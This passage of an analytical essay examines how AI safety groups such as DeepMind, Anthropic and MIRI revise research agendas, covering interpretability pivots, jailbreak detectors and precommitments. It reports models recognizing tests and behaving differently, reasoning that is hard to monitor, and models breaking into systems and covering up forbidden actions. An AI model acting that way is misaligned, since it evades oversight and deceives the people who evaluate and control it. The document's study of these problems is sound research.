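Nobody has a list of the concepts a network uses, so researchers can't check whether the latents are right. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tried the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests even when the user had added a jailbreak (text meant to get past a model's safety training). They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The test set also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous-sounding question in capital letters.

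Smith and colleagues compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a simple method that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. They expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that used only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe generalized better than the detectors built from autoencoder latents. It scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A score of 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one, and guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

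The autoencoders also lost information. When the team trained a probe on an autoencoder's copy of the activation instead of the original, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. However, the autoencoders did reveal that only the harmless examples in the training data contained questions. Fixing this flaw probably helped the linear probe, so the comparison may have been slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

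This result alone wouldn't have made Smith and colleagues change direction, but others were finding much the same. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), then both at MIT, tested autoencoders on data that was scarce, unbalanced, mislabeled or different from the training data, and found no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong competing method, even though they had wanted the autoencoders to do better. Other groups reported poor results on steering (changing a model's behavior by altering its activations) and on making models forget dangerous knowledge.

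Anthropic's test was a little more favorable to autoencoders. Its researchers built detectors for biological misuse and found that autoencoders had a slight advantage when the detectors combined evidence from the whole prompt. Kantamneni and Engels found that this kind of advantage didn't reliably hold up against a better probe.

### Why DeepMind's team changed its agenda

Google DeepMind's interpretability team first gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. On December 1, 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader pivot away from complete reverse-engineering toward problems whose solutions would directly help people prepare for artificial general intelligence.

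The team was disappointed with the progress of its own and other people's ambitious interpretability work. Autoencoders still made substantial errors, and larger ones found concepts that smaller ones had missed. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to learn what the part did. Meanwhile, studying AI models had become more informative, because they now showed behavior that safety researchers had previously only imagined.

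The team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about a real user, then subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misaligned behavior reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

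DeepMind's team also admitted that it had measured its progress badly. It spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders copy activations more accurately without using more latents. A perfect copy would have been valuable, but nobody expected one, and nobody knew what a slightly smaller error meant. The team concluded that its first six months of work after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the method, had taught it little about whether the method worked. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how misleading such a measure can be. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs captured about 71 percent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

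DeepMind now relies on proxy tasks, which have a clear result on today's models. Success on a proxy task should be evidence of progress toward a goal for future models. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team learned from these tasks that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but do worse than simple methods when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

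The team argued that the next researcher to choose a project would probably do more good with a practical one, but it didn't tell everyone to follow it, and it called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several." It also said it was hard to tell whether the ambitious approach was overcrowded. That uncertainty matters for the specialization explanation, because a team that divides labor deliberately needs a fairly good idea of what everyone else is doing.

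DeepMind's pivot is good evidence of responsiveness. The team had put a lot of work into autoencoders, and it cut back after a prediction it had made about them failed. But it could reuse much of its knowledge of how to examine and alter activations, so it probably avoided most of the penalty that scientists usually face when they change subject. It also had a respected example to follow in Redwood Research, which had left interpretability earlier, and it credited Buck Shlegeris with making some of the arguments first.

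### The case for continuing

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal defense of the goal that DeepMind had given up. He compared shallow methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and ambitious interpretability to using a debugger, which can show at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Gao also expected future AI to look very different from current models, so researchers who know why a safety method works would be better able to predict whether it will still work.

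Gao denied that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of a network by removing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the behavior remains. The field has improved on this kind of test. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, to explain one simple behavior. Gao's group has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it trained new models to be easy to understand, so the comparison somewhat favors the new method, as Gao acknowledged. He also conceded that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

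One commenter thought the goal was impossible, because an AI system contains more detail than a person can hold in mind and an explanation has to rule out hidden structure everywhere. They still wanted the field to pursue most of this research, partly because it might apply to very different AI systems.

More recent results give the ambitious approach some support. Goodfire has staked its business on it, and its *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. Many researchers had turned to autoencoders because individual neurons, the network's basic units, seemed too tangled to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on safety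 tasks. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained tools, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behavior. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

If these results hold up, the ambitious researchers may have been right about the goal but wrong to use autoencoders to reach it. A group that has spent thousands of hours on autoencoders would then have to give them up to pursue its original goal.

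### Anthropic's team kept going, then shifted

Anthropic had more reason than most to continue, since its interpretability team had pursued full understanding for years and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the subject was important. Yet the team was never committed to complicated methods, as its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Lindsey told DeepMind's team that he prefers to start with an interesting question and experiment freely, using an objective task only as a final check.

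Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described sparse autoencoders as valuable for safety work, but it also noted practical problems. Even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of them about grammar. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program therefore tried averaging the activations over each whole turn. An AI judge preferred the resulting descriptions 77 percent of the time, but they were less useful for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten (74 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary version).

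Anthropic was also developing alternatives. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of latents with ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. AI agents using the method also did better than agents using competing methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The method provides less understanding than the original agenda sought, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and the description may include things the activation doesn't contain.

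Two months later, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reported something closer to a general theory of how a model thinks. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude uses a small set of internal patterns for deliberate reasoning. When the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still spoke fluently but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. Few two-week projects aimed at a safety task would have led to this result, though it may prove useful for safety.

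*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reported that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had moved away from its long-term effort to understand networks completely and toward research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of its newer work describes at a more general level how models think.

Lindsey's reasons partly resemble DeepMind's. More capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can learn less from reading what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models had also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed people who could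 explain why. But Lindsey emphasized the growing need for interpretability in safety work, whereas DeepMind emphasized disappointment with ambitious work.

### Do near-term tasks select against deep understanding?

David Bau worried in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that the pragmatic approach leaves too little room for science. His example was Galileo, who in 1609 impressed Venice's senators with a telescope that showed distant ships, then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons around Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been wrestling with the major scientific questions of his time, not just playing with a telescope. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The example therefore supports long-term research guided by an important question more than it supports idle curiosity.

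Another concern is that if researchers keep only the methods that work best on today's tasks, they may end up with good detectors but no better understanding of the models. A method that explains how a model works may take years to develop, and a simple probe can outperform it in the meantime.

The risk depends on how long researchers test an idea before dropping it. DeepMind recommends exploring an idea for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and extending it at most once if no proxy task supports it. Suppose a good but slow idea has a 20 percent chance of showing promise in any two-week period, while a bad one has a 5 percent chance of appearing promising. After two periods, researchers will have kept 36 percent of the good ideas and about 10 percent of the bad ones. That filter is sensible if ideas are plentiful, but if only a few good ones exist, losing 64 percent of them could be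 disastrous.

DeepMind replied that researchers can keep working on a hard problem while dropping approaches that fail, and that some research needs more time. It agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought most already prefer to. It also said that a proxy task can measure understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

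This answers much, but not all, of the objection. Methods do well on tasks of this kind only when the understanding they provide is already good enough to use, and every method still scores zero on Gao's strictest tests. DeepMind's rule is therefore safer for one team than for the whole field, because if every interpretability team adopted it, nobody might stay with a method that isn't useful yet for long enough to find out whether it works.

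### What explains the different choices

The teams shared a lot of evidence. In January 2025, researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and many other institutions had jointly written about the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey and his colleague Joshua Batson gave feedback on a draft of DeepMind's announcement.

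The later careers of Kantamneni and Engels make the match even closer. They produced the same negative results together, then Engels joined DeepMind and co-wrote the announcement of its pivot, while Kantamneni joined Anthropic and helped lead the work on natural language autoencoders. Neither project continued the old approach to sparse autoencoders. Two people are a small sample, but their choices suggest that researchers at both companies were willing to try other methods, even though the companies described their larger goals differently.

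In 2025, DeepMind worked on practical problems while others continued with the ambitious ones. A commenter on Gao's essay welcomed this apparent division of labor, but Gao replied that he was speaking only for himself, and neither company described an agreement to divide the work.

Sunk investment could also explain why Anthropic kept the ambitious agenda. Anthropic had done more to build it, so it had more to lose by leaving. It also had more expertise in that agenda, which is a good reason for a specialist to stay. The same years of work produced both the investment and the expertise, so the companies' different choices in 2025 are about equally likely under either explanation.

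Anthropic later shifted in the same direction as DeepMind, within about a year. In Kitcher's model, each researcher who stays with an approach becomes more valuable when others leave, so the departure of DeepMind's researchers should have given Anthropic more reason to stay. Anthropic's shift therefore counts against deliberate coordination between the two teams. It also counts against strong inertia, since Anthropic's team changed a long-standing agenda that was still producing results. The simplest explanation may be that both teams responded to the same changes in AI, and that Anthropic took longer.

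Commercial needs could also explain it. A company whose models have broken into other people's systems needs researchers who can find out why, whatever they think of the long-term agenda. DeepMind's team denied that it had pivoted to prove itself useful to Google. Both accounts come from the teams themselves, so they have the same weakness as the histories MIRI and Redwood wrote.

### Later results that could favor one explanation

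The research on neurons could provide a fair test of whether inertia keeps these agendas in place. If it let auditors find hidden goals in the most capable models when probes, steering and reading the model's reasoning all failed, DeepMind would have a reason to move some people back to ambitious work. Refusing to do so would suggest that inertia was sustaining its new agenda too. Groups that use sparse autoencoders would have a reason to replace them. If they kept building larger ones without showing any advantage over neurons, sunk investment would become a more likely explanation for their choice.

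Gao hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018. If several more years of work explain only isolated behaviors in small, specially trained models, the groups that stayed in interpretability should respond by reducing their effort or changing their method. Continuing could still be reasonable for a small group with no competitors, but not for a large part of the field.

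The best evidence of a division of labor would be other groups taking over the work that Anthropic's team has scaled back. If Goodfire, OpenAI or university groups expand their ambitious research because Anthropic is doing less, they are paying attention to gaps in the field, but if they expand only because neurons look promising, they are responding to evidence and not necessarily to one another. The number of independent groups could also shrink. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the neuron results. An acquisition could give that research more money and access to better models, but it would also put two of the remaining ambitious efforts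 under the same management.

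## Predictions and conditions for change stated in advance

Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected sparse autoencoders to outperform a simpler method on unfamiliar requests, and cut back its work on the autoencoders after they did worse. Because the team had formed its expectation before seeing the result, it couldn't easily explain the result away. Most accounts of why an organization kept or changed its agenda are written afterwards, when the author already knows the outcome.

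### Why the timing matters

Suppose a safety team tracks eight independent measures of its progress, and each has a 50 percent chance of improving in a given year even if the research is worthless. If the team picks one measure in January, worthless research has a 50 percent chance of showing improvement. If it waits until December and reports a measure that improved, the chance is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6 percent. A donor therefore learns almost nothing about the value of the research from the December report, even if every figure in it is accurate.

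Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin flips, then lists the results and predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 flips before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Even if their lists are identical, most of us would trust the second person's prediction of the 100th flip far more. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so even if only one person in a million had a reliable way to predict coin flips, the second person would almost certainly be one of them.

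Not everyone accepts predictivism. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mainly impress the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a hypothesis proposed in advance gets its extra weight from the other grounds people usually have for proposing it. Whether or not timing matters for its own sake, a condition written down in January is useful for judging an organization because it can't have been chosen to suit December's results.

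Explanations given afterwards still provide some evidence. If someone draws many tickets from an urn and estimates the share of black ones, the draws support the estimate well, even though the estimate was based on them. According to *State of the field*, a review of the debate, predictivists now largely agree that evidence of this kind provides some support. So Soares's 2020 account of why MIRI's research program had failed is still evidence of responsiveness, even though he had named no milestone beforehand.

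### Programs that predict and programs that only repair themselves

The philosopher Imre Lakatos applied a similar idea to whole research programs. He described a program as having a hard core of claims that its supporters never give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when the evidence doesn't fit. He considered such adjustments normal in science and judged them by the predictions they produced. A program is progressive if its new versions predict facts that its rivals don't, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its supporters explain the failures afterwards.

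The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives examples of both. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory and part of a comet's path to work out when it would return, and it came back in 1758, 76 years after he observed it. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. When it happened in Russia instead, they added a new assumption to explain why.

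In AI safety, the hard core is usually a threat model, and the protective belt includes forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and what it will be like. It is normal for an organization to revise its forecasts and keep its threat model. It is harder to tell whether the threat model has led the organization to predict anything that people with other threat models did not expect. The main prediction is a catastrophe, and nobody wants to test it by waiting, so the organization needs smaller predictions that can be tested much earlier.

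Lakatos's criterion is a limited test for inertia because it applies to ideas, and an inert organization might hold a progressive idea by luck. It also sets no deadline, since Lakatos thought that degenerating programs sometimes recover, so a stubborn group can always justify waiting. It is unclear whether he thought people should always keep a degenerating program until a better one appears, so the criterion doesn't settle what a specialist should do when nobody else is working on the same problem.

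### Did capable language models count against MIRI's threat model?

MIRI's older writing often illustrated the danger of AI with stories about machines that follow instructions too literally. In a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from the center of a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. GPT-4, released in 2023, usually did what people meant. That year, Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI's leaders think alignment is easier than they had believed.

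Many readers took Barnett to be accusing MIRI of predicting that AI wouldn't understand human values. He had explicitly denied this. His argument separated two problems:

1. Developers need a function that can rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. MIRI called this value identification.
2. They also need to make an AI care about maximizing that function.

Barnett thought MIRI had expected both problems to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first was easier than expected. Understanding alone would not solve the first problem, since a system that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. But anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer.

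He supported this with MIRI's own texts. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said he had always thought that, in theory, accurate prediction was straightforward and shaping an AI's preferences was hard. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to build all of it into an AI's preferences, and they have no reliable way to build anything into them.

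A passage that Barnett quotes from MIRI's technical agenda supports both sides. In it, MIRI warned years before GPT-4 that building a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" isn't sufficient, because developers must also make it pursue them, which is Yudkowsky's point. MIRI also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's intentions in machine-readable form, which supports Barnett. But it then suggested that AI could learn values from training data, much as it learns to recognize cats, and this is closer to how GPT-4 came about than the story of the broom is.

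The argument continued over whether GPT-4's answers are useful for alignment. One commenter summarized Barnett as saying that a very short piece of code can now point to human values by telling a system to ask GPT what is good. A reply from MIRI's side was that equally short code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, which nobody thinks would solve much. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system making the decision.

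The two sides also disagreed more generally about what training corrects. A defender of MIRI argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly elsewhere too, so training tends to fix the fault, but an AI with the wrong goals can still be excellent at chemistry. A critic answered that developers choose what training penalizes and can penalize bad behavior as heavily as factual mistakes. The critic expected MIRI to respond that this works only for fairly weak systems. If that is MIRI's view, the two sides make different predictions about stronger systems.

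### What each side can fairly claim

MIRI can fairly claim that GPT-4 didn't refute its central argument, and that it didn't invent the distinction between understanding and caring as a way to explain away bad news. Barnett can also fairly claim that MIRI presented specifying goals as a serious difficulty too, and that current models seldom fail the way the old stories suggest. One forecast did fail, since Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett guessed that this expectation explains the old stories, because if AI learned to understand language only just before becoming superintelligent, developers would have no time to use that ability for alignment.

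MIRI changed its secondary assumptions (Lakatos's "protective belt") and kept its central claims (the "hard core"). This was legitimate, but it doesn't count in the program's favor, because MIRI's threat model hadn't led anyone to expect such a helpful system. More recent events fit MIRI's views better. AI models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and a model that hides an action probably knows that it broke a rule. These incidents would be much stronger evidence if MIRI and its critics had each written down in 2017 how often they expected such incidents.

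The dispute gives little evidence about whether MIRI is inert, because an organization would defend its main argument both if the argument had survived and if the organization couldn't admit a mistake. One later reviewer of the essay thought that MIRI and much of the community around it had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023, and found the replies defensive. Barnett conceded after a year that his wording had been careless. Both sides put a great deal of effort into arguing about what old essays had meant, which a few predictions with dates could have made unnecessary.

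Two participants suggested possible tests. Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. Vojta Kovarik, who agreed with MIRI that the hard part was getting powerful AI to care robustly, said he would update if developers could stop jailbreaks without adding filters to a model's inputs or outputs. Jailbreak resistance is the more useful test for MIRI's threat model because it depends on what a model does under pressure as well as on what it understands. But Kovarik didn't say how resistant the model would have to be, or by when.

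MIRI made a broader promise in 2024, to "ditch the failed belief/strategy" if an old view turned out to be wrong, but didn't say how it would decide that a view was wrong. It also reported a poll from the previous fall in which most of its researchers forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median forecast was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. These forecasts can eventually be checked, but people with quite different threat models also expect powerful AI soon, so an early arrival would be little evidence for MIRI's threat model.

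### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) instead sets out three scenarios, without committing to one view of how hard it is to make AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with AI's wider effects on society. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it, so Anthropic's job is to find safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic would then gather evidence of this and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop anyone from building it.

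Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach. Krakovna wanted different organizations to make different assumptions, whereas Anthropic tries to cover several possibilities inside one company. This lets Anthropic change its mind without abandoning its identity, but it also means that almost any research fits at least one of the scenarios. Anthropic attached no probabilities to the scenarios and gave no rule for how much effort each should get, so outsiders can't check whether it reassigned people when the evidence changed.

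Anthropic described one key sign of a pessimistic scenario, the failure of its safety techniques. But it also recognized that a dangerous AI might look safe until it became very powerful, so a model that passes extremely hard tests might be safe or might be good at pretending. If a safe model passes 95 percent of the time and a deceptive one passes 90 percent of the time, the safe model is only 1.06 times as likely to pass. Anthropic therefore resolved to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This is a sensible default, although "sufficient" is vague.

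Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether the condition for sounding the alarm has been met. Anthropic's promise about interpretability is easier to check. In 2023 it called reverse-engineering neural networks a "big, risky bet" and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising. By December 2026 its interpretability team had moved toward research with nearer-term safety benefits. This fits the promise, but Anthropic hadn't named a result or a date, so we can't tell whether it moved promptly or years late.

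Anthropic also planned to publish commitments to develop models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. It released a first version, its Responsible Scaling Policy, later in 2023 and has since revised it. Such commitments are much easier to test than general statements of open-mindedness, though less so if a company can rewrite a condition shortly before meeting it. They cover which models Anthropic builds and releases, but not what would make it give up a research agenda.

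### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues were more explicit about what Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan depends on. They assumed that:

- developers will keep using the current paradigm, in which learning and search make use of ever more computing power and data;
- AI will not stop improving when it matches the most capable people;
- nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible;
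- AI that automates research could make progress accelerate;
- general abilities will not make large jumps without a large increase in computing power, data or research effort.

DeepMind described two developments that would prove its first assumption false. Progress might slow drastically before AI became capable of severe harm, which would make much of DeepMind's research irrelevant but also remove much of the danger. Or a new paradigm might replace the current one, and DeepMind would then need to "fundamentally reconsider our approach". It reviewed evidence only for the period up to 2030 and expected to revise some assumptions. Neither development had happened by December 2026, so DeepMind has not yet had to reconsider its approach on these grounds.

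Almost no outcome could disprove the assumptions about timing and acceleration. Powerful AI could arrive in 2027 or 2060 without contradicting the claim that its date is uncertain, and a slow decade wouldn't prove that acceleration had been implausible. The assumptions are reasonable for planning, but readers can't use them to judge whether the planner responds to evidence.

The assumption about jumps is more informative. Shah and colleagues could tolerate sudden improvements that were not too large, too frequent or too general. They came close to giving a number for size. They thought the most worrying surprises would require a leap from chance performance to more than 90 percent accuracy in one step, and they found only a few examples in published research. One was GPT-3's leap on a set of math word problems, after a more than tenfold increase in training computation. They gave no comparable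 figures for frequency or generality.

The assumption also has an exception that could become important. If AI systems take over research and progress suddenly speeds up, the assumption still holds, because their work counts as additional research effort. Shah and colleagues announced this exception in advance, so it isn't the kind of after-the-fact repair Lakatos criticized. But the research effort of thousands of AI agents is hard to measure, so a defender of the plan could attribute almost any surprise to an increase in it.

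All five assumptions are about how AI will develop, and none is about what would make misalignment less worrying. The clearest change at DeepMind since the plan appeared was the interpretability team's shift away from complete reverse-engineering, and the assumptions played little part in it.

| Organization | Condition | Threshold | Date | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | An old belief or strategy proves wrong | None | None | Abandon it |
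| Anthropic | Evidence points to a pessimistic scenario | None | None | Gather proof and sound the alarm |
| Anthropic | Other work looks more promising than interpretability | None | None | Change direction |
| Google DeepMind | A new paradigm replaces the current one | None | None, though the evidence runs to 2030 | Fundamentally reconsider the plan |

The statements in the table have likelihood ratios close to 1, since an inert organization could make every one of them without any risk to its agenda. Their vagueness isn't in itself a sign of inertia, though, because evidence in this field often takes a form nobody foresaw, and a precise promise can force an organization to act on a misleading result.

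### A specimen commitment

Suppose a nonprofit with 12 researchers studies why AI systems break rules they understand. Its threat model implies that the most capable models will do this in at least 1 percent of tasks where breaking a rule would help them. A rival view is that ordinary training will reduce the rate to 0.1 percent or less. The nonprofit could publish the following commitment (all numbers are invented).

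| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Observation | An outside evaluator gives the most capable public model 2,000 tasks in which breaking a rule would help, and counts how often the model breaks a rule that it has stated correctly |
| Threshold | Eight violations or fewer |
| Date | The evaluator publishes the result by December 31, 2028 |
| Response | Within six months, eight of the 12 researchers move to a different agenda, and the nonprofit explains the decision publicly |

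If the true rate is 1 percent, we should expect about 20 violations, and the chance of seeing eight or fewer is about 0.2 percent. If it is 0.1 percent, as the rival view predicts, we should expect two, and the chance is above 99.9 percent. Seeing eight or fewer is therefore roughly 500 times as likely on the rival view. If the true rate is 0.4 percent, which neither side predicted, there is about a 59 percent chance that the researchers will have to change their agenda.

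This calculation assumes that the model behaves as it would outside a test. Suppose the nonprofit's threat model is right, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model recognizes the tests and behaves well throughout them. The chance of eight or fewer violations then rises from 0.2 percent to about 10 percent, so the result is only about 10 times as likely under the rival view as under the nonprofit's. Running more tasks would hardly help. The evaluator should instead check for signs that the model recognized the tests, or use records of real work. The nonprofit should say beforehand which signs would invalidate the result. Otherwise, it could use this excuse whenever the result went against it.

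The commitment keeps four researchers on the agenda because one good result wouldn't rule out the danger. Kitcher's model also suggests that a field should usually leave a few people on an approach whose prospects have fallen. The commitment gives the nonprofit six months, which is enough time to finish current projects. If the evaluator finds nine or more violations, everyone can stay on the agenda, but the nonprofit should publish a new condition with a later date.

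If the result falls below the threshold, observers can learn about AI from the result and about the nonprofit from whether it keeps its promise. Suppose a deliberate specialist would keep the promise 80 percent of the time and an inert organization 20 percent, since public embarrassment moves even some inert ones. Keeping the promise would then favor deliberate specialization by a likelihood ratio of 4, and breaking it would favor inertia by the same ratio. But an inert organization could protect itself by choosing a threshold that has only a 2 percent chance of requiring it to act. Independent forecasters should therefore estimate that chance before the commitment takes effect.

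A specialist should also be willing to promise to change its agenda if enough other organizations take up the same work. The nonprofit could agree that if two other groups, each with at least five full-time researchers, are running similar tests by the same date, it will give them its materials and move most of its staff to a more neglected problem. An inert organization would probably find this promise harder to make than the first, because it would have to leave its agenda just as others were adopting it.

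## Publication records

Few AI safety organizations have said in advance what would make them give up an agenda, but nearly all publish research. Papers and blog posts have dates, authors and subjects, so they show what people worked on without relying on anyone's memory. They also cover organizations that have never written their own history.

Researchers usually measure change by sorting papers by topic, calculating each topic's share of the year's output, and comparing years. A topic's share can change because existing researchers switch topics or because newcomers enter the field, so a study also has to track authors to tell which happened.

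### Changed minds and turnover

Suppose a topic rises from 40 to 60 percent of a field's output over five years. Continuing authors, meaning those who published in both years, produce half the output each time. If c is their share of output, then

change in the topic's share = c × (C₂ − C₁) + (1 − c) × (N₂ − L₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the shares of continuing authors' work that was on the topic in the first and second years. L₁ is the first-year share for people who later left, and N₂ is the second-year share for the newcomers who replaced them.

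| Group | Share of output | On the topic, first year | On the topic, second year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing authors | 50% | 40% | 44% | 2 points |
| Leavers, then newcomers | 50% | 40% | 76% | 18 points |

Of the 20-point rise, 2 points come from people changing their minds and 18 from turnover. Most of the field's established researchers carried on as before, so the overall rise could be mistaken for a strong response to new evidence.

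The large contribution from turnover fits both institutional inertia and deliberate specialization. Akerlof and Michaillat's model and Hannan and Freeman's theory both imply that a field changes mainly through new people or new organizations. But newcomers would also do most of the work on a new topic in a field of sensible specialists, because they have no expertise to lose.

The 2 points are more informative, but only if we know what happened to the older topics. Continuing authors did 60 percent of their work on other topics in the first year and 56 percent in the second, a net move of about one in 15 of those papers. If experiments had discredited the older topics, that would be very little movement, since five of the seven people on the weaker approach should have left in the earlier 20-researcher example. If the older topics were as promising as ever, staying would be reasonable. A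 good study would therefore compare topics that had bad news with topics that didn't. If 30 percent of continuing authors left the topics with bad news within two years and 10 percent left the others, the 20-point difference would be evidence that authors respond to bad news.

Growth makes turnover matter more. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual list of active research agendas, puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year, which would multiply output by about 2.5 in five years. Suppose nobody leaves and the original authors keep writing the same number of papers, 40 percent of them on the topic. Newcomers will then write about 60 percent of all papers. If 76 percent of their papers are on the topic, its share will rise to about 62 percent without anyone changing their mind.

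The split is harder to interpret for a single organization. Redwood's leaders changed their minds about interpretability, and most of the staff then left. Counting authors would attribute much of that change to turnover, although it began with a decision by people who stayed. A study of organizations should therefore track agenda-setters separately from everyone else.

Researchers who study publication records have to decide how to count papers with several authors. If one established researcher and three newcomers write a paper together, each could get a quarter of the credit. Crediting the whole paper to the established researcher would make supervisors seem to change topic whenever their students did.

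### What the existing maps count

*Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, is an early survey of the field. The material they collected included 23 books, 420 newsletter summaries and 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, as well as 1,679 papers from neighboring fields and 1,000 unrelated ones for comparison. Their analysis focused on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work, and arXiv, a public server for papers. Output grew rapidly between 2012 and 2022, and a few researchers wrote far more articles than the rest.

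Kirchner and colleagues then used software to sort the articles into clusters. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), there were five:

- agent alignment, about systems trained to act in a real or simulated environment;
- foundational theory;
- tool alignment, about systems that classify or generate things without acting on their own;
- AI governance;
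- value alignment, about learning what people want.

These clusters are now mainly of historical interest. Language models fell under tool alignment in 2022, but today's leading models also work as agents. Anyone who extended the categories to 2026 would have to choose where to put most current research, and that choice could make a large shift appear or hide one.

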